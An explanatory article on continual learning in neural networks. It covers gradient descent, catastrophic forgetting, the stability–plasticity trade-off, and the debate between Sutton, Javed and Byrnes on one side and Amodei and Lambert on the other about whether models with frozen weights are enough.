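# Continual learning in neural networks and the limits of gradient-based training

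## How neural networks are trained, and what continual learning asks of them

Continual learning means gaining new knowledge and skills from a changing stream of experience while keeping, and building on, the old. People and other animals do this all their lives, but artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and most of what is now called AI, mostly do not. Engineers train a network on a large amount of data, then stop training and deploy it. New inputs do not change the network after that. Researchers disagree about how serious this limitation is, what causes it and what would remove it. Much of the disagreement depends on details of how training works.

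### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another unit. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the output is useful. A large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, stores whatever it learned in training in billions of weights, and in some cases more than a trillion.

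Adjusting them requires a measure of error, called the loss. A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over many positions, so a confident wrong guess adds a lot to the loss and a confident right one adds almost nothing. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) shows a typical pattern for a model trained on 7.1 trillion tokens. The loss drops sharply early on and then declines slowly to about 1.7, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of around 18% for the right token.

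Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing all the weights in small steps:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the slopes in one backward sweep through the network.

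A network with a single weight shows how the rule works. Suppose the network multiplies its input by w, w is 1, and the right answer for the input 2 is 6. The output is 2, the squared error is 16, and the slope of that error with respect to w is −16. With η at 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, the output rises to 3.6, and the error falls to 5.76. Further steps bring w towards 3. The formula includes only the loss on the current data, with no term for anything the network learned earlier from other data.

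### Shuffled batches

Ideally each step would use the gradient averaged over the entire dataset, but this takes far too much computation. *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a well-known image classifier trained on 1.28 million pictures. With batches of 256 pictures, training takes 450,000 steps. If each of those steps used the full dataset, training would need 5,000 times as much computation.

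Engineers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples. The batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, and the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size. The randomness is essential. If training went through all the mathematics in a dataset and then all the cookery, the later batches would give a good estimate of the gradient for cookery but no information about mathematics. Shuffling mixes the two, so each step reflects the whole dataset, including the parts the network saw long ago.

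Neural networks traditionally train on the same data many times, with the data reshuffled before each pass. Language models usually train on most of their data no more than once. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a pretraining run takes 100,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. That is about 210 billion tokens, or about 9% of the available corpus. No example repeats, but each random batch still represents the corpus as a whole.

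Batch training in this sense assumes a fixed dataset to sample from and, usually, a point at which training ends. With a constant learning rate η, the weights keep fluctuating around a good solution, more widely the larger η is, so practitioners usually lower η as training goes on. This makes sense when the best solution stays the same, but a learner whose environment keeps changing cannot shrink its steps towards zero without losing the ability to adapt.

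### Pretraining, post-training and release

A language model is trained in several stages, each starting from the checkpoint (the saved weights) from the previous stage. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, some of which were pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens. Mid-training continues with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Post-training then improves the model in selected domains, especially on long tasks that it must carry out as an agent. This stage consists partly of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates demonstrations, and partly of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its attempts instead of from right answers.

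The data are therefore shuffled within a stage but not across stages. The pipeline is already a short sequence of different tasks, and developers treat it that way. For example, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a study of mid-training for coding models, includes experiments on how much of the old pretraining data to mix in with the new, a technique called replay.

Then the company releases the model and the weights stop changing. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from early 2026, explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. The article adds that this offers some protection, because if every piece of feedback changed the model, malicious users could soon teach it to be racist. It also quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi as saying that safety tests done before release may no longer hold for a model that keeps learning.

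Instead, developers improve models by releasing new versions. In *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between upgrades that continue training from the old weights and upgrades that retrain from scratch, carrying over only the data and methods. After a retrained upgrade, a firm that has tuned the old model for medicine or law must either stay on that version or repeat its tuning on the new one. Training can also continue after release. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, pools data from large numbers of users and uses it to update the weights of some of its models.

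### Learning in the weights and learning in the context

A language model's output depends on its weights and its context window, which is the text and other input it can take into account at once. Training changes the weights, while a user changes only the context. A model shown a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task will often perform it better without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The improvement lasts as long as the examples stay in the window. In Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the researcher Andrew Lampinen points out that a model will not remember an explanation from one conversation in the next unless it can write notes for itself. The "memory" in commercial chatbots works in roughly this way. The software stores notes in a separate database and puts them back into the context when they seem relevant.

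Some researchers count updating a model's context, without changing its weights, as continual learning. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) keeps a model's weights fixed and updates only a body of text (prompts and descriptions of skills) after each batch of new tasks. It then measures gains on the new tasks and losses on the old ones, as one would for a network in training. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, disagrees that this is continual learning. When an interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* suggested that chatbots learn about their users, he replied that their weights never change. Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, made the point more carefully. He said that new context changes the model's state, but the model learned how to respond to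 such a state during training.

Lampinen takes a third view, that the sharp line between the two kinds of learning comes from how current systems are built. Animal memory works on timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime without such a boundary. The definition of continual learning does not mention weights, so it seems wrong to rule out context without giving a reason. The better question, which experiments can address, is how much new skill a context can hold and for how long.

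### What continual learning demands

van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, define the subject as learning incrementally from a non-stationary stream of data, one whose make-up changes over time. A learner in that position has to keep what it knows. It has to stay able to learn what is new. And what it learns at one time ought to help with what it learns at another.

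Stability is a network's ability to keep old knowledge, and catastrophic forgetting is the sudden loss of that knowledge. Backward transfer, a common measure of stability, is the average change in the network's score on each earlier task, from just after it learned the task to the end of the whole sequence. For example, if a network learns three tasks in turn, and its score falls from 90 to 60 on the first and from 80 to 75 on the second, its backward transfer is (−30 − 5)/2, or −17.5. A positive value means that later learning improved the average score on earlier tasks.

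Plasticity is the ability to learn from new data. A network can become slower to learn new things without forgetting anything it already knows. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) gives a good test of plasticity, which is whether a model can still improve on a new target within a fixed training budget after extended training.

Transfer occurs when learning one task helps with another. Someone who plays the piano will usually find the violin easier to learn (forward transfer), and learning the violin may in turn improve their piano playing (backward transfer). Forward transfer matters most when data are scarce. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) notes that with plenty of examples, a model can reach its best performance on a task without help from past learning. Lampinen thinks current language models are weakest at forward transfer when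 data are scarce, given how many related tasks they have already seen.

A developer could prevent forgetting by retraining the network on all the data seen so far, or by keeping a separate network for every task. But retraining takes a great deal of computation as data accumulate, and separate networks share nothing, so learning one task can't help with another. Continual learning is hard because the learner must meet all these demands at once with limited memory and computation.

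There is also a trade-off between stability and plasticity. A network with η set to zero forgets nothing but also learns nothing, while a high η lets each new example overwrite much of what the network has learned. The psychologist Stephen Grossberg described this stability-plasticity dilemma in the early 1980s, and there is recent evidence of it inside language models. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on sequences of classification tasks and examined how cleanly the internal representations separated the categories. By this measure, models that gained more on new tasks lost more on old ones. The correlation averaged −0.74 and was negative in all 150 combinations of model, method and metric. These combinations overlap heavily, and all ten models have fewer than a billion weights, so the correlation may not hold more generally.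 In the models' actual answers, the correlation was weak and its sign varied from model to model.

### The ones and twos experiment

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen first reported catastrophic forgetting in 1989, after teaching a small network to add. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the experiment. They trained the network on the seventeen sums that involve a one, from 1+1 up to 9+1 and 1+9, until it got them all right. They then trained it on the seventeen sums that involve a two. Within five rounds, its score on the ones had dropped to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the old sums right.

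The result was alarming because it differed from how people forget. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", say) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first list too, but gradually. Some early neural network researchers had expected the same of their models, guessing that the many tiny weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on the old one.

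As van de Ven and colleagues stress, a network that forgets one task while learning another can typically learn both if the training interleaves them. The forgetting is therefore due to the order of the data, not to the network being too small to hold both sets of sums.

It is less clear how much the network had really lost. French describes later work in which networks that appeared to have forgotten everything relearned the old material very quickly, though not in every case. Kim and colleagues found something similar in language models. After training each model on a sequence of tasks, they retrained only the final layer, which turns internal representations into words, and left the rest unchanged. For models trained with replay or with a penalty for drifting from their earlier outputs, this closed 96–99% of the gap to a model trained on all the tasks together. For models trained on one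 task after another with no protection, it closed about three quarters. Much of the knowledge that seems erased is therefore still in the model, but the output layer can no longer use it properly. The model still gives users wrong answers, but the surviving knowledge affects how hard the damage would be to repair.

A network's design also affects whether it forgets. Ruiz-Garcia (2021), in *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, returned to the ones and twos with a network that adds binary numbers column by column, passes a carry along, and has only sixteen adjustable numbers. He trained it by ordinary gradient descent, first on the ones and then on the twos. The error on the ones kept falling during training on the twos, because both sets of sums use the same procedure. This network had most of the method of addition built into it, and nobody knows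 how to do the same for tasks in general. Still, this one case refutes the claim that gradient descent on sequential data must cause forgetting.

### Four things that go by one name

Critics of current AI often blame "gradient-based batch training" for the lack of continual learning. The phrase covers four separate things:

- the gradient rule, which determines how the weights change, given some data and a loss;
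- the shuffled, fixed dataset, which determines what data go into each step;
- the training objective, which determines what counts as an error;
- the decision to freeze the weights at release, which determines when the changing stops.

Any of these features of training can change while the others stay the same. McCloskey and Cohen kept the gradient rule but did not shuffle examples across tasks. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of next-token prediction as its objective, but still updates the weights by gradient steps. Cursor updates its models after release but continues to use large batches.

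Claims about the four are separate but easy to confuse, as the interview with Sutton and Javed illustrates. Javed says that pretraining and post-training are fine, and that the one big disagreement is over not letting models learn afterwards, which is an objection to freezing. But Sutton also objects to training on supplied right answers, since no animal receives examples of how to move its muscles, and that concerns the objective. He says that following gradients is too slow to sustain learning, which concerns the rule. Javed complains that a batch pooled from thousands of users cannot teach one person's copy something specific, which concerns the data. These may all be good objections, but each needs its own evidence. The remedy they propose is milder than one might expect. Their algorithm, continual backprop, is ordinary backpropagation with a steady supply of new, randomly initialised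 units, and they want to combine it with a separately learned step size for every weight.

The distinction also weakens the other side's argument. Models with fixed weights can be very capable, but this does not show that gradient descent could support a lifetime of learning if the weights were free to change.

### Three disputed claims

The boldest disputed claim is that current training methods prevent a network from learning throughout its life. Sutton and Javed hold a version of this view. They think that updating today's models one example at a time would destroy what the models already know, and that the solution is a new learning algorithm, used from the start of training. In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence,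 agreed. Others are more optimistic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is quoted in Transformer as saying there is some evidence that the problem is not as difficult as it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI went further, arguing that scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway.

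Few people seem to think that a new architecture alone would remove the obstacle. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *LLMs aren't Bitter-Lesson-pilled*, Patel attributes a similar view to Sutton, that language models will need a new architecture before they can learn on the job, however far developers scale them. "Architecture" usually means the layout of a network, how its units connect and what they compute, but Sutton's own proposal in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* is a design for an entire agent, including its learning rules and planning. Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, is closer to the usual sense, with some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. Its lead author, Ali Behrouz, said he doubted that it would be enough, and Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought it probably just made the model forget a little less.

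The last claim is about hardware. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and multiply them with the numbers that represent the text so far. Fetching often takes longer than multiplying, so operators serve many users together and read the weights once for all of them. This works only while those users share the same weights. Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues that artificial general intelligence will not happen because of physical limits of this kind, above all the time and energy it takes to move data. Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego and the company Together AI, disagrees. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where the two set out their cases, Fu answers that developers still leave much of existing hardware's performance unused.

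## The case that a different way of learning is needed

Sutton and Javed think that training a model first and using it afterwards is the wrong way to build a general learner. Sutton told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that before the current boom in AI nobody would have said "continual learning", because all learning was continual. People and animals learn while they act, not in a separate phase. That July, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, he and Javed left Keen Technologies, an AI company founded by the programmer John Carmack, to start Oak Lab. They want to build agents that learn from experience instead of from large datasets.

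Javed's best example is people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, although their brains may have relied on the lost sense for twenty years. Javed accepts that a model can keep some information in its context, but he thinks a change this deep requires changing the weights.

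### Experience instead of imitation

In Sutton's picture, learning starts from a stream of experience in which an agent senses something, acts, and receives a reward (a number that measures how well it is doing), over and over for its whole life. It learns predictions about this stream, such as what will follow if it takes a certain action. As Sutton explained to Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025), the agent can test each prediction by waiting to see what happens. Nobody has to supply the right answer, so the agent never has to stop learning.

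In pretraining, a language model is given the right answer at every step, which is the next token in the text. Once users start talking to the model, nobody tells it what it should have said. A model that learns only from supplied answers therefore has to stop learning when they run out. This is the strongest part of Sutton's objection to imitation, because it connects the training objective to the separate training phase.

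Patel objected that a language model makes predictions all the time, and that one can ask it what a user will say next. Sutton answered that the model would reply to the question but would not be surprised if the user said something else, in the sense that it would not change. He also said that the next token is only what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. That last point is not quite right, because pretraining text includes letters with their replies and experiments with their results, and a model in training has to predict those replies and results too. But Sutton is right that after release, a wrong prediction does not change the model's weights.

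Sutton also thinks that language models lack a goal, since predicting a token doesn't influence which token comes next. Patel pointed out that reinforcement learning gives them a goal, and that a model had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton granted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considers mathematics a special case because its rules are given from the start, whereas an agent in the physical world has to discover the consequences of its actions. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports his broader claim, made in June 2026, that generative AI cannot evaluate its own outputs and so cannot make real discoveries. This claim is too strong for mathematics, where models have found new proofs with the help of software that can check them.

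Imitation might still be a good place to start. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed, but considers imitation a small addition to trial and error. When Patel asked why a language model could not be the basis for learning from experience, Sutton said that nothing in principle rules it out, but that researchers who began with human knowledge have always clung to that knowledge, and more scalable methods have overtaken them. His 2019 essay The Bitter Lesson makes this argument.

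Javed is less strict, and accepts any amount of pretraining if the learning continues afterwards. David Silver, a former student of Sutton's who worked on AlphaGo, is at least as strict as Sutton. His investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe his company's plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." A pattern in the history of AI gives a reason to be wary of starting from imitation, but it doesn't show that a pretrained model can't go on to learn from experience. Learning from experience alone also takes a lot of data at present. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that Waymo's driving model has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation, many orders of magnitude more than a person needs to learn to drive.

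### A world bigger than any agent

Sutton and Javed's deeper reason for continual learning is the big world hypothesis. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023) gives Javed's definition, which is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent could not represent the best policy (rule for choosing actions) even with unlimited data. One reason is that the world contains other agents, and two equally complex systems cannot each hold a complete model of the other, however large they are. An agent therefore has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world it is in.

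Suppose a learner with a single adjustable number has to predict a quantity that is 0 for a hundred steps, then 10 for a hundred steps, then 0 again, and so on. The best fixed prediction is 5, which has a squared error of 25 at every step. A learner that moves halfway towards each new observation is off by 10 just after a change, then by 5, then by 2.5. Its squared errors add up to about 133 over the hundred steps, or 1.3 per step. This learner does far better than any fixed prediction, even though it forgets the old value after each change.

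But a fixed rule, "predict the last observation", does even better, with an average squared error of 1. Only the observation it uses changes. So in a big world something in the agent has to keep changing, but it does not have to be the weights. A language model's context also changes, and the big world hypothesis leaves open how far a changing context can replace changes to the weights.

Sutton and Javed also use the hypothesis to argue against synthetic data, which is training data generated by software. Sutton calls it "a big mistake", because any program that generates a world is far smaller than the real one. The program will leave out details such as the wear in a particular robot's motors or what the person across the table is thinking. Javed adds that someone has to decide which synthetic data are good. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, as bats do, a company would first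 need experts who knew how to simulate echolocation.

The Sequoia Capital investors interviewing Javed objected that newer self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that teams of engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it. He wants the agent to do this itself by learning a simulator from experience. His reply implies that simulation works where the engineers' labour is worth paying for. That labour should get cheaper as AI takes over more engineering.

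The argument is stronger for details that nobody could have prepared for. Sutton told Patel that new employees become useful by learning about the particular people they work with and what those people like. No developer could put all of that into a model in advance. A company that releases a new model every few months also updates its approximations. Those updates may be frequent enough for facts that everyone shares, but they won't capture the habits of one office.

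*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) expresses the hypothesis mathematically. Earlier researchers had usually imposed a limit on the agent, such as a cap on its memory, which makes it hard to study what happens as agents grow. The paper instead places the agent inside its world. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell turns black or white depending on its own state and the states of its eight neighbours. The grid can carry out any computation, and the agent is a pattern that occupies a finite part of it, so the world is bigger than the agent however large the agent grows.

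They then score agents by "interactivity", which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. Complexity means the length of the shortest program that would produce the behaviour. In this setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. This result is not very surprising, because in practice they measure interactivity by how much continued learning reduces prediction error, compared with an agent that has stopped learning. Real tasks may not reward continual learning as this score does by design.

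Their experiment is more informative about today's methods. Deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain their interactivity, while deep linear networks, which can represent far fewer functions, improved as they grew. But the task was synthetic, and Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) had already complained in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that existing synthetic environments change in unnatural ways and do not really capture a small agent in a big world. There is still little direct evidence of how much a real agent loses when it stops learning.

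### The Oak architecture

Oak is Sutton's design for an agent that never stops learning. The name stands for "options and knowledge", according to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (Hu, 2026), a report on a talk Sutton gave in Shanghai. The design builds on a standard agent with four parts. Perception summarizes the current situation, the policy chooses an action, the value function estimates future reward, and the transition model predicts what an action will lead to.

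The value function lets the agent learn from distant goals. In chess the reward comes only at the end, but capturing a piece raises the estimated chance of winning at once, and the agent treats that rise as a reward for the move. In its simplest form the signal is

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward at this step, V(s) is the estimate before the move and V(s′) is the estimate after it. If a capture lifts the estimate from 0.5 to 0.7 and the game goes on, δ is 0.2, and the agent becomes more likely to make that move in similar positions. Sutton invented this method, temporal difference learning.

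Nobody could plan a trip from California to Edmonton one muscle movement at a time, so the agent also needs abstractions. Sutton's NeurIPS abstract describes a five-step cycle for building them. A household robot, for example, might construct the feature "the door is open" and then set itself the subtask of making that feature true. Next it learns an option, a way of behaving that completes the subtask and then stops. It learns a model of the option, which predicts the situation it will be in afterwards. Finally, it plans with that model, treating "open the door" as a single move.

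The agent chooses its own subtasks. Sutton compares the agent to a baby that plays with something until there is nothing more to learn from it, then moves on. He told Jin (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, that an agent that can measure its own learning progress could use that progress as an internal reward.

None of this excludes gradient descent. Sutton objects to the separate training phase and to imitation, not to gradients themselves, and his own algorithm, continual backpropagation, still relies on gradient steps. He did tell Patel that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems a network has trained on, but that nothing in it favours solutions that generalise well. He regards catastrophic forgetting as a case of bad generalisation. The Decoder quotes him as calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas.

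Oak is still a plan. Hu reports that Sutton admits nobody can build it yet and that general intelligence may take five, ten or even twenty years. The hardest part may be the transition model. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero learned a model and planned with it in board games and Atari games. This contradicts Sutton's claim in the 2026 interview that no existing system does both, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, is safer.

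### Why an imitator cannot stand in for a learner

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a network with fixed weights can do, without relying on the size of the world.

He starts with systems that clearly keep learning. DeepMind's deep Q-network of 2013 learned to play Atari games from random starting weights. It predicted the future score for each possible action and adjusted its weights when the predictions were wrong. After millions of steps it played well, without copying expert examples.

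Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trains on a record of a Q-network improving over a million steps of the game Breakout. The transformer learns to predict each next move. Engineers then freeze its weights and let it continue playing by itself. Would it keep improving over the next ten million moves, as the Q-network would have?

Byrnes thinks a transformer with fixed weights cannot imitate a Q-network's learning over a long training run. The Q-network's later skill depends on weights produced by millions of updates, each building on the one before. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those updates in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes the context. He accepts that a transformer can imitate a few steps of gradient descent this way, but each step needs at least one layer, so a network with 100 layers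 can imitate at most about 100 steps in a single pass.

With unlimited computing power, an ideal imitator could succeed by searching through every possible program, finding the Q-network's own learning algorithm and running it. But Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm becomes after millions of updates is to perform the updates, and anyone who does that has built a continual learner and no longer needs the imitator.

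Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate someone who has just spent a month on introductory category theory, but it cannot imitate the years-long process of building a field that is absent from its training data. He expects that a group of human geniuses sealed in a data centre for a hundred years, with a virtual world to live in, would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He does not expect this of language models with fixed weights, however long their context windows.

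Byrnes warns readers not to conclude that language models are dumb or that they cannot scale to superintelligence. His argument also does not cover systems that gather new data and keep training the model's weights on them. He would count such a system as a continual learner, whether or not it worked well. He doubts that language models could teach themselves new concepts this way, but his argument about imitation does not depend on that doubt. He expects the eventual solution to be explicit code that updates weights, perhaps by gradient descent. Like Sutton, he objects to freezing the weights rather than to training them with gradients.

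### Notes, practice and unfamiliar concepts

One reply is that language models do not have to do all their learning in one pass. An agent can write notes for itself, and every token it generates becomes input to the next pass. A 100-layer network generating a thousand tokens can run up to 100,000 layers in sequence, so the limit on a single pass no longer applies. Byrnes answers that notes don't help if the model's weights contain no concepts for what the notes describe.

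Byrnes uses linear algebra as a test case. He predicts that a language model trained from scratch on text without any linear algebra, or anything that depends on it, would fail at hard questions that go beyond a textbook on the subject placed in its context window. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A student builds up these ideas over weeks or months, and each one changes how she reads the next page. The model has the same weights on every pass, so it has to make sense of the whole subject within its layers each time. Any notes it has written only add to the text it has to interpret.

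Transformers save some of their work in the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from every layer for every earlier token. But information in a transformer only moves upwards through the layers. If it takes 60 of a network's 100 layers to work out an idea, later tokens can use the result only in the top 40. The result can get back to the first layer only through generated tokens, each of which carries at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens.

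Critics of the argument think it may be enough for a model to write explanations for itself. An explanation might suit the model's early layers so well that they could quickly pick up an idea that took a long computation to find. Mathematicians also passed on linear algebra in writing, but their readers' brains changed as they studied, and Byrnes thinks the subject would have stayed unintelligible to them otherwise.

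Developers can also train models to learn within a context. In reinforcement learning on long tasks, a model that learns something early and uses it later earns more reward, so training favours weights that are good at this. Some who expect the approach to work concede that current models are bad at forming new concepts in context, and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach this. Byrnes thinks his argument applies here too, because the weights still stop changing when training ends. But his argument is about scale, not about what is possible in principle. A fixed network could easily run some simple learning algorithms in its context, such as those that only keep a running average of the reward from each option they have tried. The difficulty comes with algorithms whose millions of updates depend on one another.

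Several groups have trained transformers on the histories of reinforcement learning agents, hoping that the transformers would learn how to learn. Byrnes finds the papers he has read unpersuasive, because a transformer that matches the agent's best score in fewer attempts may only have learned the agent's final strategy. He suggests ending the training record while the agent is still mediocre, then checking whether the transformer, with its weights frozen, can beat everything in the record at the same game. If it kept improving for millions of moves, as the agent would have, that would count heavily against his argument.

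Success in the linear algebra experiment would count against Byrnes's wider view. The model would have to solve problems that the textbook does not cover and then build on its own solutions without any change to its weights. Byrnes knew of nobody who had tried the experiment, and it would be hard to do cleanly because so much other text depends on linear algebra. New theorems from existing models do not settle the question, since he already grants that models can combine familiar concepts in new ways. Even if the model failed, language models might still be able to do most jobs, including much of AI research, because that work may need few concepts missing from their training data.

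## The case that present methods are enough

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI accept that language models do not learn as people do, but they doubt that this will hold AI back much. A model already learns by updating its weights during training and from its context during use. If developers keep improving both, continual learning may add little.

### Learning before the job and on the job

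In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel pressed Amodei on how much data training requires. Amodei conceded that it is puzzling that pretraining takes trillions of tokens, far more words than any person hears. But a network starts from random weights, while a newborn's brain already has structure from evolution. He therefore placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and learning within a lifetime, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, inefficient training matters less than how well the trained model learns from its context.

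He thinks finished models do this well. A window of a million tokens holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. He said broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He was unsure of that, but confident that the two methods would bring in trillions of dollars in revenue.

Patel answered with the example of his video editors, who spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. He still hires people even for text-only tasks, such as picking clips from a transcript. In 2025 he had rated the models 5 out of 10 at this kind of work, and by the time of the interview he gave them perhaps 7. But he still could not help them improve at the job as he would help an employee.

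Amodei expects a model to do the editor's job by looking through past edits, reading what viewers write online and asking the staff questions. He pointed to programming, where some Anthropic engineers no longer write any code themselves, and users rarely complain that Claude hasn't spent a year at the company. Patel thought programming was a special case because the codebase serves as an external memory. Amodei replied that this supported his case, because if reading the codebase replaces six months of getting to know it, what a new employee learns in those months is information, which a context window can hold.

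This is a good reply for programming. It applies to other jobs only to the extent that someone has recorded what those jobs require. A history of edits contains the editor's choices but few of the reasons for them.

An employee's experience would also take up a lot of context. Suppose an employee reads and hears 50,000 words each working day. At about four tokens for every three words, six months of that is more than 8 million tokens. Video takes up far more, and in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel puts an hour of it at around a million tokens. Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem. Developers have to train models on longer contexts and then find the memory to serve them, and he said that a model trained only on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel sees this as a hint that skill at short tasks does not simply carry over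 to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

### A systems problem

Lambert had replied to Patel's earlier complaint in a 2025 issue of his newsletter, Interconnects. He called learning on the job "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" and objected to the aim of making models more like people. He compared the industry to engineers who are turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a 737 and have no reason to go back to copying birds.

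He thought the models mostly lacked information. He knew of nobody who had put the full context of their job into a form that a model could read. GPT-5 Pro estimated that everything he had published in the newsletter totaled only 500,000 tokens, which would fit in an existing context window, but he had never tried loading it. He agreed that language models without memory features were "hopeless" at continual learning. With better memory, smarter retrieval and stronger models, he expected the result to look the same as continual learning from the outside. He predicted better context management in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027.

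In retrieval, a program searches a store of documents and copies the relevant passages into the model's context, so the context window doesn't have to hold everything at once. Transformer dates the method to work by Meta researchers in 2020 and notes that ChatGPT uses it whenever it searches the web. The program still has to find the right passage, which is hard when the model can't identify what information it lacks.

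*Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports a result that fits Lambert's diagnosis well. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on a version of ARC, a family of tests built from unfamiliar puzzles. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions too. When the reasoning was kept and older material was summarised instead of deleted, the model's score on the public tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. Only the handling of the context had changed, so the lower score understated how well the model could learn when it kept what it had worked out.

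Lambert thinks this approach may not lead to superintelligence. He also thinks that work such as novel biological research needs skills that the internet doesn't have many examples of, so models would have to learn them from scratch through reinforcement learning.

### Training models to write notes

In a proposal called prosaic continual learning, the model writes a few short notes and detailed documentation after each task. The notes, such as which language the company prefers, stay in its context from then on. The documentation goes into files that the model can open when it needs them.

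Coding agents already work somewhat like this, but not very well. To write a good note, a model has to distinguish information that came from today's work from information already in its weights, then predict how a fresh copy of itself, without today's experience, will interpret the note. Early memory features often stored irrelevant facts, and some models bring up their notes when they aren't relevant.

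The proposal is to train this skill directly by reinforcement learning. A model finishes a task and writes its notes, and fresh copies then attempt further tasks with those notes in hand. The reward for the whole sequence is roughly

R = S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ − λT

where the S terms are the scores on the tasks, T is the length of the notes in tokens, and λ is a small number that discourages padding. Most of the further tasks would resemble the first. About one in ten would be unrelated, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes.

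The notes will eventually fill the context window. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and each task needs half of it, leaving the other half for notes. A model that completes ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes for each will fill that space in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which would receive the notes and compress them. If the notes grow by only 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts more than a year. Companies would pass private knowledge from one model to the next in writing, so they would not have to repeat their own tuning with every release. General ability would improve through ordinary retraining.

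This sketch has not been tested by experiment, and it depends on a day's lessons fitting into a few thousand tokens. That seems plausible for a company's preferences and procedures, but less so for a new way of thinking about a problem.

### What scale has and has not fixed

In Infinite Faculty, Andrew Lampinen argues that researchers spent decades on the wrong problem. He thinks catastrophic forgetting looked so serious because they studied small networks trained from scratch, whereas large pretrained models suffer much less from it. Part of his evidence is that language models are trained in stages on very different data, which would fail if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before.

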